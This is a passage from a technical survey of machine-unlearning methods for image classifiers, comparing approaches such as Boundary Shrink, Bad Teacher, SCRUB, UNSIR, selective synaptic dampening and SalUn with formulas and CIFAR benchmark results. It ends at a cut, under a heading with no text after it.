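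Chen and colleagues designed two methods of their own that choose labels less arbitrarily. They had noticed that a retrained model assigns most images of a missing class to particular neighbouring classes, as it assigns automobiles to trucks. Boundary Shrink looks for the neighbour of each image x with true label y:

1. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the original model's loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y, w_o)), where ε sets the size of the change.
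2. Run x′ through the original model and record the class it predicts.
3. Fine-tune the network on the unaltered image x with that class as its label.

The first step borrows from adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to cause an error. An attacker has to keep ε small so that people do not notice the change, but Boundary Shrink does not need to hide it. Chen and colleagues therefore use a fairly large ε so that one step usually moves the image into another class.

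Boundary Expanding saves time by skipping this search. It adds an extra output class to the network (an eleventh for CIFAR-10) and trains the network to assign all the forgotten images to it. It then deletes the extra class, so the network divides its predictions for those images among the original classes. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Expanding ran 29.7 times as fast as retraining, compared with 4.8 times for Boundary Shrink.

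Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding use only the forget set, and in this test neither removed the class completely. After Boundary Shrink, the model still classified 5.94% of the forgotten training images correctly, compared with 8.96% after Boundary Expanding and 10.40% after random labelling. On test images of the retained classes, Boundary Shrink scored 83.13%, better than random labelling, and Boundary Expanding scored 81.07%, slightly worse, so the main advantage of Boundary Expanding is speed.

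Chen and colleagues designed the two methods to forget whole classes, but later papers also apply them to random samples. The reasoning behind the methods does not hold there, because a retrained model still classifies most randomly removed images correctly, while Boundary Shrink would train the network to misclassify them.

### Learning from a teacher

Relabelling replaces an image's label with a single different class. A teacher-based method trains a "student" network on the probabilities that another network, the "teacher", assigns to all the classes for that image. The student starts as a copy of the original model.

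Bad Teacher, from Chundawat and colleagues, uses two teachers. The competent one is the original model, and the incompetent one is a network with random weights that has never trained on anything. If S(x), T_o(x) and T_bad(x) are the probabilities from the student, the original model and the random network, the loss for an image x is

The student S is trained to minimise KL( T_bad(x) ‖ S(x) ) if x is in the forget set and KL( T_o(x) ‖ S(x) ) if x is in the retain set.

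The student learns to imitate the random network on the forgotten images and the original model on everything else. In the CIFAR experiments, the student trained for one epoch on the whole forget set and 30% of the retain set. The random network can be replaced with a few lines of code that give every class an equal probability and add some noise.

Bad Teacher comes close to retraining on accuracy. In the CIFAR-20 subclass task, Chundawat and colleagues' ResNet-18 classified 2% of rockets and 84% of seascapes correctly after unlearning, compared with 3% and 83% for the retrained model. The results of the membership attack were further apart. The attack's average probability that a rocket image was in the training data was 0.98 for the original model, 0.52 for the retrained model and 0.00 for Bad Teacher. For seascapes, it was 0.88 for the retrained model and 0.42 for Bad Teacher. Chundawat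 and colleagues count lower probabilities as better, but if the retrained model is the standard, Bad Teacher has over-forgotten. This is probably because the random network makes low-confidence predictions for every image, whereas a retrained model often classifies a rocket as some other object with fairly high confidence. Chundawat and colleagues warn against this kind of failure in their example of the Boeing and the mushroom.

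Chundawat and colleagues also tried a partly trained teacher, a network trained for one epoch on half of the retain set. This reduced the divergence between the student's outputs and the retrained model's from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets, but increased it from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms.

SCRUB (scalable remembering and unlearning unbound), from Kurmanji and colleagues, has only one teacher, the original model. The student learns to agree with it on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set. Let d(x; w) be the divergence KL( T_o(x) ‖ S(x) ) when the student has weights w. SCRUB minimises

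α · mean_r d(x; w) + γ L_r(w) − mean_f d(x; w),

where mean_r and mean_f are averages over the retain set and the forget set, and α and γ are adjustable. The objective resembles that of NegGrad+, but its forget term raises the divergence from the original model's predictions instead of the error on the true label, and it has an extra term that keeps the student close to the original model elsewhere.

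Kurmanji and colleagues found this objective hard to optimise directly because its terms conflicted, which made the loss oscillate. SCRUB therefore alternates between one epoch of increasing the divergence on the forget set and one epoch of training on the retain set, then finishes with several more retain epochs to repair any damage.

A test with wrong labels shows how the two teacher-based methods, Bad Teacher and SCRUB, differ. Kurmanji and colleagues took five CIFAR-10 classes and swapped the labels of 50 training images from each of two classes. They trained a ResNet on this data, then unlearned the 100 mislabelled images. The original model confused the two classes on 92 of 200 test images, and a model retrained without the mislabelled images did so on 18. Fine-tuning reduced this only to 79 and NegGrad+ to 69, while Bad Teacher reached 27 and SCRUB 20. But Bad Teacher replaced much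 of the confusion between the two classes with other errors, and still misclassified 47% of the 200 images, compared with 24% for the retrained model and 19% for SCRUB.

SCRUB has the opposite weakness to fine-tuning. It drives error on the forget set as high as it can, because the divergence there has no upper limit. This suits removing wrong labels but not protecting privacy. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, unlearning made the images easier to identify: an attack distinguished forgotten from unseen images with 78.00% accuracy, up from 65.33% on the original model.

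To correct this, they added a "rewinding" step, which gives SCRUB+R:

1. Save a copy of the student after every epoch.
2. At the end, measure the student's error on held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set.
3. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The held-out error is a proxy for the error of a retrained model, which would take a lot of computation to obtain. Rewinding reduced the attack's accuracy to 58.67%, compared with 54.00% for the retrained model.

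### Damaging the network and repairing it

Some methods disrupt the network first and rely on the retain set to restore what it should keep. UNSIR (unlearning by selective impair and repair), from Tarun and colleagues, does this for whole classes without using a single forgotten image. It first creates synthetic noise images N by solving

minimise −L(N, y_f) + 0.1 ‖N‖,

where y_f is the label of the class to forget. The network's weights stay fixed while the pixels of N change, until the network gives the noise as little probability as possible of belonging to that class. The second term keeps the pixel values small. Without it, the network could come to associate the label with large pixel values in general.

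In the "impair" step, the network trains for one epoch at a high learning rate on a mix of this noise, labelled y_f, and ordinary images from the retained classes. The network learns to associate the label with patterns that look nothing like the class, which overwrites what it had learned about the class. In the "repair" step, it trains for one more epoch on the retained images alone. For CIFAR-10, Tarun and colleagues used 1,000 images from each retained class. The whole procedure took less than four seconds, compared with 617 seconds for retraining.

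UNSIR's repair step does not fully restore accuracy on the remaining classes. After one CIFAR-10 class was removed, ResNet-18 scored 0% on that class and 71.06% on the others, compared with 78.32% for the retrained model. With All-CNN the gap was 12 points. UNSIR also does not apply to random samples, because its noise represents a label, and a random sample shares its label with images that the network must keep. Tarun and colleagues exclude this task from their method's scope.

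Two similar methods came from a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report that 1,121 teams took part between September and November 2023. The task was to make a network that estimated age from faces forget some people's photographs, in at most about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. The score multiplied a measure of forgetting by the network's accuracy on the retained and test data, relative to a retrained model's, so a team could not win by ruining the network's accuracy. Cadet and colleagues later ran seven of the leading entries on CIFAR, and those that had placed second and fifth in the competition did especially well.

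Masked Small Gradients, the second-place entry, works in three steps:

1. Add up, for each weight, the gradients from descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. Apart from its sign, the total is g = ∇L_r(w) − ∇L_f(w).
2. Reset the weights for which the absolute value of g is smallest to fresh starting values.
3. Train on the retain set, with smaller updates for the weights that were not reset.

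A weight has a small g when changing it would make little difference to either loss, or when the same change would lower both losses by about the same amount. These may not be the right weights to reset, because a weight that strongly affects the forget set but barely affects the retain set has a large g and is not reset. The reset may work mainly because the network has to relearn many weights from the retain set alone. If it cannot relearn them well, accuracy falls everywhere, as it did in the CIFAR-100 test described earlier.

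Convolution Transpose, the fifth-place entry, is simpler still. It transposes the filters in the convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to a local pattern, and swapping its rows and columns turns a detector of horizontal edges into a detector of vertical ones. The network no longer works properly, but its filters keep some useful structure, which is probably why it recovers faster than a network with random weights. The method doesn't use the forget set, so it disrupts the whole network and cannot target those images. The amount of retraining determines how much accuracy returns and how much time the method saves.

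### Which images each method needs

The methods make different demands on a developer who has received a deletion request:

| Retain set | Forget set | Further training | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Fine-tuning, CF-k, EU-k, ℓ1-sparse, UNSIR, Convolution Transpose |
| No | Yes | Yes | Gradient ascent, basic random labelling, Boundary Shrink, Boundary Expanding |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | NegGrad+, successive random labels, Bad Teacher, SCRUB, Masked Small Gradients |
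| Yes | Yes | No | Influence unlearning |
| No | No, but needs a log of each batch's updates | No, unless a repair follows | Amnesiac unlearning by subtraction |

Tarun and colleagues argue that a company may have to delete a person's images immediately and then have no right to use them, even for unlearning. That would rule out every method that trains on the forget set or computes gradients from it. Another company may no longer have its original training data but receive the images to forget with the request. Gradient ascent and the boundary methods would still work, but the company would have no retained images to repair the damage they cause.

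Benchmarks seldom account for differences in the data that methods need. Cadet and colleagues gave every method access to the retain set, the forget set and a separate validation set, so their ranking doesn't reflect that gradient ascent needs less data than NegGrad+.

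## Selective synaptic dampening (SSD)

SSD edits the original model once and does no further training. It measures how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the full training data, then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the full data. Foster and colleagues based it on earlier findings that large networks memorise particular training images and that weights in the later layers specialise in particular features. They reasoned that shrinking the most specialised weights would erase memorised details but keep general knowledge. For example, a network might still detect a person in a photograph but no longer recognise who it is.

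### Diagonal Fisher information

SSD measures importance with the diagonal Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood for each weight. For weight i and a set of images D, it is

F_i(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_{(x,y) in D} ( ∂ log p(y | x, w) / ∂w_i )²,

where p(y | x, w) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y for image x. A large value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change these probabilities.

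SSD squares each image's gradient before averaging because the gradients of different images can have opposite signs. If one image has a gradient of +3 for some weight and another has −3, their average is 0 even though the loss on both images depends on the weight, while the average of their squares is 9. At the end of training, the average unsquared gradient over the whole training set is close to zero for every weight, so it could not separate important weights from unimportant ones.

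The second derivative of the loss measures sensitivity more directly but takes much more computation. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information approximates it and needs only first derivatives. In theory, the Fisher information averages over labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities, but SSD uses only the label recorded in the dataset. "Diagonal" means the measure gives one number per weight and ignores how pairs of weights act together.

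### Fisher forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues had already used the diagonal Fisher information for unlearning. Their method, Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to every weight:

w_i′ = w_i + c · F_i(D_r)^(−1/4) · n_i.

Here n_i is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and c sets the overall amount of noise. Weights that matter less to the retain set receive more noise. If one weight's importance is 10,000 times lower than another's, its noise is ten times larger. The formula doesn't use importance to the forget set.

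The noise is meant to hide the difference between the original and retrained weights. If the same noise is added to both models, the divergence between them is at most

½ · average over seeds of Σ_i (w_i − w_i^r)² / σ_i²,

where w_i^r is the weight after retraining from the same random seed and σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise. When the two sets of weights are far apart, only a great deal of noise can hide the difference, and that much noise ruins the network. The full theory also moves the original weights towards the retrained ones before adding noise, but Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal approximation too crude for this step and left it out. They kept the weights close in another way, by pretraining a small network on CIFAR-100 and then training it on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate.

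Under those conditions the method worked fairly well. After the network forgot one CIFAR-10 class, its error was 100% on that class and 2.6% on the retain set, where a retrained model made no errors. Foster and colleagues got much worse results when they used Fisher forgetting on ResNet-18. Retain accuracy fell to 1.18% on CIFAR-100, between 5% and 6% on CIFAR-20 and 12.74% on CIFAR-10, close to random guessing in each case. Their networks were larger and did not have the same pretraining, so the original and retrained weights were probably much further apart.

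Fisher forgetting was also slower than retraining, taking almost eight hours to remove the rocket class from CIFAR-100, compared with half an hour for retraining. Its run time rose almost in proportion to the number of classes, from about 3,200 seconds with 10 classes to 6,000 with 20 and 28,700 with 100. This is probably because it averages over the network's predicted labels, which takes a separate gradient for every possible label. SSD needs only one gradient per image, for the recorded label.

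### How SSD changes the weights

SSD has two settings. The threshold α determines which weights it changes, and λ determines how strongly it shrinks them. It works as follows:

1. After training, compute F_i(D) for every weight on all the training data and store the results.
2. When a deletion request arrives, compute F_i(D_f) on the forget set.
3. Select every weight for which F_i(D_f) > α · F_i(D).
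4. Multiply each selected weight by β_i = min( λ · F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1 ).

For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues set α = 10 and λ = 1. Suppose a weight of 0.50 is 25 times as important to the forget set as to the training data overall. This ratio is above the threshold of 10, so SSD multiplies the weight by β = 1/25 = 0.04, which reduces it to 0.02. If the ratio were 8, SSD would leave the weight unchanged.

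Foster and colleagues developed this rule from a cruder one, which zeroes every weight that has any importance to the forget set. That would destroy the network, because nearly all weights have some importance to almost any set of images. SSD instead compares each weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the rest of the data, which protects weights that are important to both.

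The comparison uses the whole training set instead of the retain set so that the developer can compute F_i(D) once, keep one number per weight and delete the training images. Step 1 accounts for about 84% of SSD's own computing time, and later requests can skip it. Foster and colleagues reported 120 seconds in total for the CIFAR-100 rocket class, but loading and testing the unmodified model took 111 seconds by itself, so the edit added about nine seconds.

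### How gradual the dampening is

Foster and colleagues objected to setting selected weights to zero because that treats a weight just above the threshold in the same way as one far above it. They describe dampening as a graded alternative, in which a weight shrinks in proportion to how specialised it is. The default settings leave little room for this. For any selected weight,

F_i(D_f) > α · F_i(D), so F_i(D) / F_i(D_f) < 1/α, and therefore β_i < λ/α.

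With α = 10 and λ = 1, every selected weight has β below 0.1 and loses more than 90% of its value. A weight with a ratio of 9.9 stays the same, while one with a ratio of 10.1 falls to 9.9% of its value. The settings for a face-recognition dataset, α = 50 and λ = 0.1, leave each selected weight with less than 0.2% of its value. If λ were equal to α, dampening would start gradually, and a weight just above the threshold would barely change. With both set to 10, a weight with a ratio of 25 would keep 40% of its value.

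The size of the forget set narrows the range further. If the forget set makes up a share s of the training data, then

F_i(D) = s · F_i(D_f) + (1 − s) · F_i(D_r).

The last term cannot be negative, so F_i(D_f)/F_i(D) cannot exceed 1/s. The table shows the effect of this limit for α = 10 and λ = 1. Its last column, α(1 − s)/(1 − αs), gives how many times more important a weight must be to the forget set than to the retain set before SSD selects it.

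| Forget set | Share of training data | Highest possible ratio | β for selected weights | Required ratio to the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | 0.2% | 500 | 0.002 to 0.1 | 10.2 |
| One CIFAR-100 class | 1% | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 11 |
| One CIFAR-20 superclass | 5% | 20 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 19 |
| One CIFAR-10 class, or a random 10% | 10% | 10 | No weight is selected | None is high enough |

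Foster and colleagues argue that importance on the full training set is nearly identical to importance on the retain set because forget sets are usually small. That is a good approximation for one CIFAR-100 class, but by 5% of the data it has almost doubled the effective threshold. At 10%, SSD with its default threshold would do nothing. (The published code calculates importance slightly differently and can exceed these limits, as explained below.)

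Dampening can still be useful even if it is hardly gradual. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, varied both settings for the rocket class and found that λ made little difference except at zero, where accuracy fell sharply. On this evidence, a selected weight needs to keep some of its value, but the amount matters little. They suggest that weights set to exactly zero act like dead neurons. This explanation is tentative, because a weight that has lost 99% of its value should behave almost like one at zero.

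### Results for whole classes

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They compared it with fine-tuning, Bad Teacher, amnesiac unlearning by relabelling and UNSIR. Their membership attack used the entropy of the network's outputs. These are the ResNet-18 results for the rocket class of CIFAR-100:

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Member rate |
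|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.27% | 80.90% | 93.40% |
| Retrained | 72.83% | 0.00% | 1.04% |
| SSD | 74.54% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| Bad Teacher | 74.53% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| UNSIR | 73.89% | 28.66% | 1.94% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 73.34% | 0.00% | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.05% | 0.00% | 13.70% |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights and matched the retrained model closely. Bad Teacher did about as well, with almost identical retain accuracy and a member rate about one point from the retrained model's. Unlike Bad Teacher, SSD needs no further training and no stored images from the retain set.

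For ResNet-18, the retrained model's retain accuracy is a questionable target because it is 3.4 points below the original model's. Removing one class in a hundred should not make the other 99 harder to classify, and retraining the vision transformer raised retain accuracy. The ResNet-18 gap probably comes from differences in training, so SSD's higher retain accuracy isn't evidence that it improves on retraining.

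The results for other CIFAR-100 classes are mostly similar. Averaged over the five classes that Foster and colleagues removed from ResNet-18, SSD's member rate differed from the retrained model's by 1.9 points, compared with 2.0 for Bad Teacher and 1.3 for UNSIR. However, SSD reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0%, while UNSIR left it between 12% and 29%.

SSD can achieve a good member rate and still seriously damage the model. On the "baby" class, it brought the member rate to 5.40%, only three points above the retrained model's, but retain accuracy fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. Raising α from 10 to 20 brought retain accuracy back to 72.98% and kept forget accuracy at zero. Foster and colleagues had tuned the settings only on rockets and the "vehicles 2" superclass, and the threshold that worked for rockets was too low for babies.

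A model can also have a low member rate without having fully forgotten a class. After SSD was used to remove the "electrical devices" superclass from the vision transformer, the attack labelled only 1.32% of the class's images as training data, down from 91.60%. Yet the network still classified 53.53% of the class correctly, while a retrained model classified none of it correctly. Dampening may have made the network less confident, which can cause an entropy-based attack to miss training images even when the network still classifies them correctly.

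### Results for subclasses

SSD has more trouble when the forget set shares a label with images that remain. Foster and colleagues removed five subclasses from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-20, with these results:

| Subclass | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, SSD | Member rate, retrained | Member rate, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 10.74% | 2.17% | 3.85% | 10.80% |
| Mushroom | 10.48% | 0.78% | 2.27% | 4.00% |
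| Lamp | 22.95% | 0.00% | 4.29% | 2.00% |
| Sea | 91.47% | 75.35% | 52.09% | 21.80% |
| Baby | 80.03% | 8.85% | 44.82% | 1.40% |

Because the remaining landscapes resemble the sea, the retrained model is confident enough on sea images that the attack labels about half of them as training data. SSD reduces this share to 21.80%, which is clearly over-forgetting. The "baby" result is much worse, because SSD makes the network misclassify about nine in ten images that a retrained model would usually get right.

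This failure follows from the selection rule. SSD shrinks a weight because it matters more for sea images than for the average training image, but the formula does not estimate how well a new network could recognise the sea by learning from the other landscapes. For rockets, which the remaining vehicles resemble less, a large drop in accuracy happens to be roughly correct.

Foster and colleagues point out that on sea images, SSD's member rate was closer to the retrained model's than those of Bad Teacher (0.00%) and amnesiac unlearning (4.45%). Fine-tuning's member rate was closer still, at 62.82%, but fine-tuning lost almost ten points of retain accuracy. Averaged over the five subclasses, the gap in member rate from the retrained model was 14.0 points for fine-tuning, 16.9 for SSD and 21.4 for Bad Teacher. On forget accuracy, Bad Teacher was closer to the retrained model than SSD, with an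 average gap of 6.7 points compared with 25.7.

With the vision transformer, Foster and colleagues raised α to 25 for subclasses. SSD then matched the retrained model almost exactly on baby images, with member rates of 77.20% and 77.37%. On sea images it forgot too little, with a member rate of 82.20% against the retrained model's 65.96%.

### The test with 100 random images

For random-sample forgetting, Foster and colleagues removed 100 images from CIFAR-10. SSD came close to the retrained ResNet-18, but so did the original model:

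| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.71% | 95.30% | 75.78% |
| Retrained | 91.45% | 94.10% | 74.22% |
| SSD | 88.68% | 93.61% | 72.65% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.02% | 90.00% | 74.58% |
| Bad Teacher | 90.21% | 90.00% | 49.28% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 90.16% | 59.04% | 25.18% |

The original model's member rate differs from the retrained model's by 1.56 points, and SSD's differs by 1.57 points in the opposite direction. The forget set has 100 images, so each gap amounts to less than two images. By chance alone, a rate of about 75% would vary by roughly four points between sets of this size.

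SSD comes 0.7 points closer than the original model to the retrained model's forget accuracy, but it lowers retain accuracy by two points on average. That drop has a standard deviation of 3.36 points, so some random forget sets must have caused much more damage than others. With the vision transformer, the original model's attack score was also closer to the retrained model's, at 1.0 point away compared with 6.2 for SSD.

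The test therefore cannot show that SSD removed anything, although it does expose the over-forgetting of Bad Teacher and amnesiac unlearning.

SSD's selection rule is also less informative for this task. A random sample resembles the whole training set, so most weights should be about equally important to both, with ratios close to 1. A handful of unusual images probably depend heavily on the few weights whose ratios exceed 10. Foster and colleagues list better methods and measurements for random forget sets as future work, because the important weights overlap so much.

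### Loss-Free SSD

SSD needs the correct labels of the images to be forgotten to compute its gradients. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) removed this requirement, for cases where labels are missing or unreliable, in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*. For example, a developer might want to remove a catalogue of copyrighted images as a precaution, without knowing how they were labelled in the training set or whether they were in it.

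Loss-Free SSD (LFSSD) measures how much a weight affects the network's output instead of its loss. If f(x; w) is the vector of outputs for image x, the importance of weight i is

Ω_i(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} | ∂ ‖f(x; w)‖² / ∂w_i |,

where ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. Reducing the outputs to a single number means that each image needs only one gradient, not one for each class. The selection and dampening steps stay the same, with Ω in place of F.

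The same value of α therefore sets a different threshold in the two methods. SSD compares squared gradients, so at α = 10, gradients on the forget set must typically be about 3.2 times as large as on the full data. LFSSD compares absolute values, so they must be about ten times as large.

On whole CIFAR-100 classes, LFSSD did slightly less damage than SSD. After it removed rockets from ResNet-18, retain accuracy was 75.67% (against 74.54% for SSD), and both forget accuracy and the member rate were zero. A retrained model's member rate was 1.04%, so LFSSD came about as close to it as SSD did. For rockets, a wide range of thresholds also worked:

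| Score | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 25 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy | 16.87% | 74.72% | 75.67% | 76.10% | 76.32% |
| Forget accuracy | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 71.88% |
| Member rate | 26.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 29.40% |

At α = 50 the network still recognised most rockets, but the member rate had fallen to 29.40%, from 93.40% in the original model. As with electrical devices, the attack score overstated the forgetting.

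LFSSD over-forgets subclasses even more than SSD. Its accuracy on sea images was 18.06%, compared with 75.35% for SSD and 91.47% for the retrained model. On babies it was 0.78%, compared with 80.03% for the retrained model. In the test with 100 random images, Foster and colleagues lowered α to 3.5 and got a member rate of 73.86%, within half a point of the retrained model's. The original model's rate was only 1.56 points away, so this result has the same weakness as SSD's.

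### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold, α, depends on the task. Schoepf and colleagues found that SSD worked with α between about 10 and 80 when forgetting the rocket class in CIFAR-100, but only between about 5 and 25 when the same images were a subclass in CIFAR-20. A threshold below the range damages the network, and one above it fails to make the network forget the images. A developer who receives a deletion request cannot know the range without testing several values.

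Their adaptive version of SSD sets λ to 1 and chooses α from the size of the forget set. It ranks all the weights by the ratio F_i(D_f)/F_i(D) and selects those above the percentile

p = 100 − log( 1 + 100 · |D_f|/|D| ).

With the natural logarithm, this selects the top 0.7% of weights when the forget set is 1% of the data and the top 2.4% when it is 10%. The logarithm reflects an assumption that similar images share the weights that memorise them, so the number of weights to change grows more slowly than the number of images. This also avoids a problem with a fixed α of 10, which may select no weights when the forget set is large. But the percentile depends only on the number of images, so the rule would give the same percentile for the rocket and sea subclasses, although a retrained model correctly classifies most sea images and few rocket images.

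Cho, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *FiCABU*, criticise SSD for using the same α and λ in every layer. They counted the weights that SSD selects and found that most are in the later layers, where networks tend to store details of particular classes. Their method, which they designed for small devices, makes two changes:

- It edits the network from the last layer backwards and stops once accuracy on the forget set has fallen to the level of random guessing.
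- It multiplies both α and λ by a factor that rises from 1 in the last layer to 10 in the first.

Because the factor multiplies both settings, λ/α stays at 0.1 for ResNet-18, and every selected weight still loses more than 90% of its value. The early layers change less mainly because far fewer of their weights cross the higher threshold. On CIFAR-20, this scaling raised ResNet-18's average retain accuracy slightly, from 92.28% to 92.58%, compared with 96.95% for the original model. Stopping early helped more, raising retain accuracy to 93.07% and cutting the computation by 87.5%.

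Neither change addresses over-forgetting. Cho and colleagues aim for random-guess accuracy, which is 5% on CIFAR-20, and test only classes on which SSD reaches it. That target would be wrong for the sea class. They also do not compare their results with a retrained model.

The published SSD code further complicates the choice of α. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found that the code averages the gradients within each batch of images before squaring them, although the formula squares each image's gradient first. In the earlier example with gradients of +3 and −3, the code would give an importance of 0 instead of 9 if both images were in the same batch. The result therefore depends on how the code shuffles the images, so this version of SSD is not fully deterministic, although the SSD paper calls the method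 deterministic.

Squaring batch-averaged gradients instead of each image's gradient can change whether SSD selects a weight. If a weight's gradients over a set of images have mean m and variance v, its correct importance is m² + v, but random batches of size B give about m² + v/B. For example, a weight might have m = 0 and v = 1 on the full training data, and m = 1 and v = 4 on the forget set. The correct ratio of forget-set importance to full-data importance is 5, below the threshold of 10. With batches of 64, the ratio is (1 + 4/64)/(1/64) = 68, and SSD shrinks the weight to about 1.5% of its value. This effect should be strongest when the forget set is a single class, because its images are likely to push a weight in the same direction.

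Foster and colleagues found α = 10 using the batch-averaged version, so there is no reason to expect that value to suit the corrected version. Lanyon and colleagues kept the same settings in their corrected version and left retuning to later work. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) also uses a threshold of 10 and λ = 1, and squares each record's gradient separately. Results for "SSD" with the same stated settings can therefore come from different changes to the model's weights.

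### Repeated requests

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD has no mathematical guarantee of forgetting, that it depends on suitable values of α and λ, and that it can process only a limited number of requests. Each edit removes some of the network's capacity, and SSD has no repair step to restore it. Poor settings remove capacity faster. With α = 10, the "baby" request alone would have lowered the network's accuracy by more than 30 points.

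The stored importances describe the network before any edits, so they are out of date when a developer reuses them for a second edit. Foster and colleagues expect this to be harmless, since each edit changes few weights and an outdated value would at worst protect a weight that SSD had already shrunk. That may not hold if the first edit damaged the network. The network would then make more errors, and its gradients on the next forget set would probably be larger. More weights would exceed the threshold set by the old importances, and the second edit could do more damage than the first. Recomputing the importances would avoid this, but only if the developer had kept the training data.

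## Saliency unlearning (SalUn)

SalUn trains the original model further but changes only some of its weights. Fan and colleagues built it on random labelling, which tends to over-forget. They find the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive, freeze all the others, and train the selected weights on wrong labels.

SalUn is named after saliency maps, which use gradients to mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. SalUn marks weights instead. It assumes that networks are partly modular, so that one set of weights can change without disrupting the rest. ℓ1-sparse unlearning relies on a similar idea, but Fan and colleagues objected that a good pattern of zeros can be hard to find and that the sparse network may be less accurate. SalUn freezes some weights at their original values instead of setting them to zero.

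### The mask and the update

SalUn first computes the gradient of the forget-set loss at the original weights, g = ∇L_f(w_o), using the true labels. The saliency mask has one entry per weight:

m_i = 1 if |g_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise.

By default, the threshold γ is the median of the absolute gradients, so SalUn trains half of the weights. The unlearned model combines trained and original weights,

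w_u = m ⊙ w + (1 − m) ⊙ w_o,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Give each image in the forget set a random label other than its true one.
2. Compute the mask m once and keep it fixed.
3. Combine the relabelled images with the retain set, which keeps its true labels.
4. Train on this mixture for about 10 epochs, multiplying every gradient by the mask: w ← w − η (m ⊙ ∇L(w)).

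The table shows one training step for a network with four weights, at a learning rate η of 0.1. The absolute forget gradients are 0.03, 0.40, 0.01 and 0.25, so their median is 0.14 and the mask selects the second and fourth weights.

| Weight | Original value | Forget gradient g | Mask | Training gradient | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
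| 3 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The first weight has a large training gradient, and ordinary random labelling would have moved it to 0.47. SalUn leaves it at 0.50 because the weight's forget gradient was small when SalUn computed the mask.

SalUn and SSD both select weights by their gradients, but SSD squares each image's gradient before averaging, while SalUn averages first. In SalUn, opposite gradients from two forgotten images therefore cancel out, and the weight will probably stay frozen. Unlike SSD, SalUn doesn't compare against the full training data when it builds its mask, so it can select a weight that matters just as much to the retained images. SalUn relies on training with the retain set to limit the damage.

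### The loss

With y′ for the wrong label, ℓ for the cross-entropy loss on one image and N for the number of training images, the loss in step 4 is

L(w) = (1/N) [ Σ_{(x,y) in D_f} ℓ(w; x, y′) + Σ_{(x,y) in D_r} ℓ(w; x, y) ].

Fan and colleagues' formula for image classification has only the first sum, but their pseudo-code trains on both the forget and retain sets. Implementing the formula alone would produce a different method, in which only the frozen weights would preserve accuracy on the retain set.

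Because the two sets are pooled, the balance between the sums depends on the size of the forget set. Forgetting a tenth of the training data leaves nine correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one. Forgetting a single CIFAR-100 class leaves 99, and forgetting half of the data leaves only one. Larger forget sets therefore train the network more strongly towards the wrong labels.

For random samples, fully minimising the loss would also give the wrong result. The network would give every forgotten image its wrong label, for an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 100%, whereas a model retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10 has a UA of only 5.24%. SalUn comes close to the retrained model's UA because it stops long before it has fitted the wrong labels. The learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of trainable weights determine how closely it fits them. In class forgetting, fully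 minimising the loss gives the same UA as retraining, since a retrained model misclassifies every image of the missing class.

### The soft-threshold variant

SalUn-soft does not choose the trainable weights in advance. It allows every weight to change but adds a penalty on the total change:

L(w) + β ‖w − w_o‖₁.

After each ordinary gradient step, SalUn-soft pulls every weight back towards its original value by ηβ. A weight that has moved less than this returns exactly to that value. If ηβ is 0.02, for example, a change of 0.05 shrinks to 0.03 and a change of 0.01 disappears. SalUn-soft penalises how far the weights have moved, using the same kind of penalty that ℓ1-sparse unlearning applies to their size.

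Fan and colleagues got their best results by reducing β steadily during training. They report that SalUn-soft does not outperform the original in practice, and suggest that it does worse because it does not strictly limit which weights change. SalUn did better with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where its average gap from the retrained model was 1.15 points with 10% of the images forgotten, compared with 2.19 for SalUn-soft. But in their results for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, SalUn-soft had the smaller gap at all five sizes of forget set, for example 0.94 against 1.29 at 10%.

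### Results on CIFAR-10

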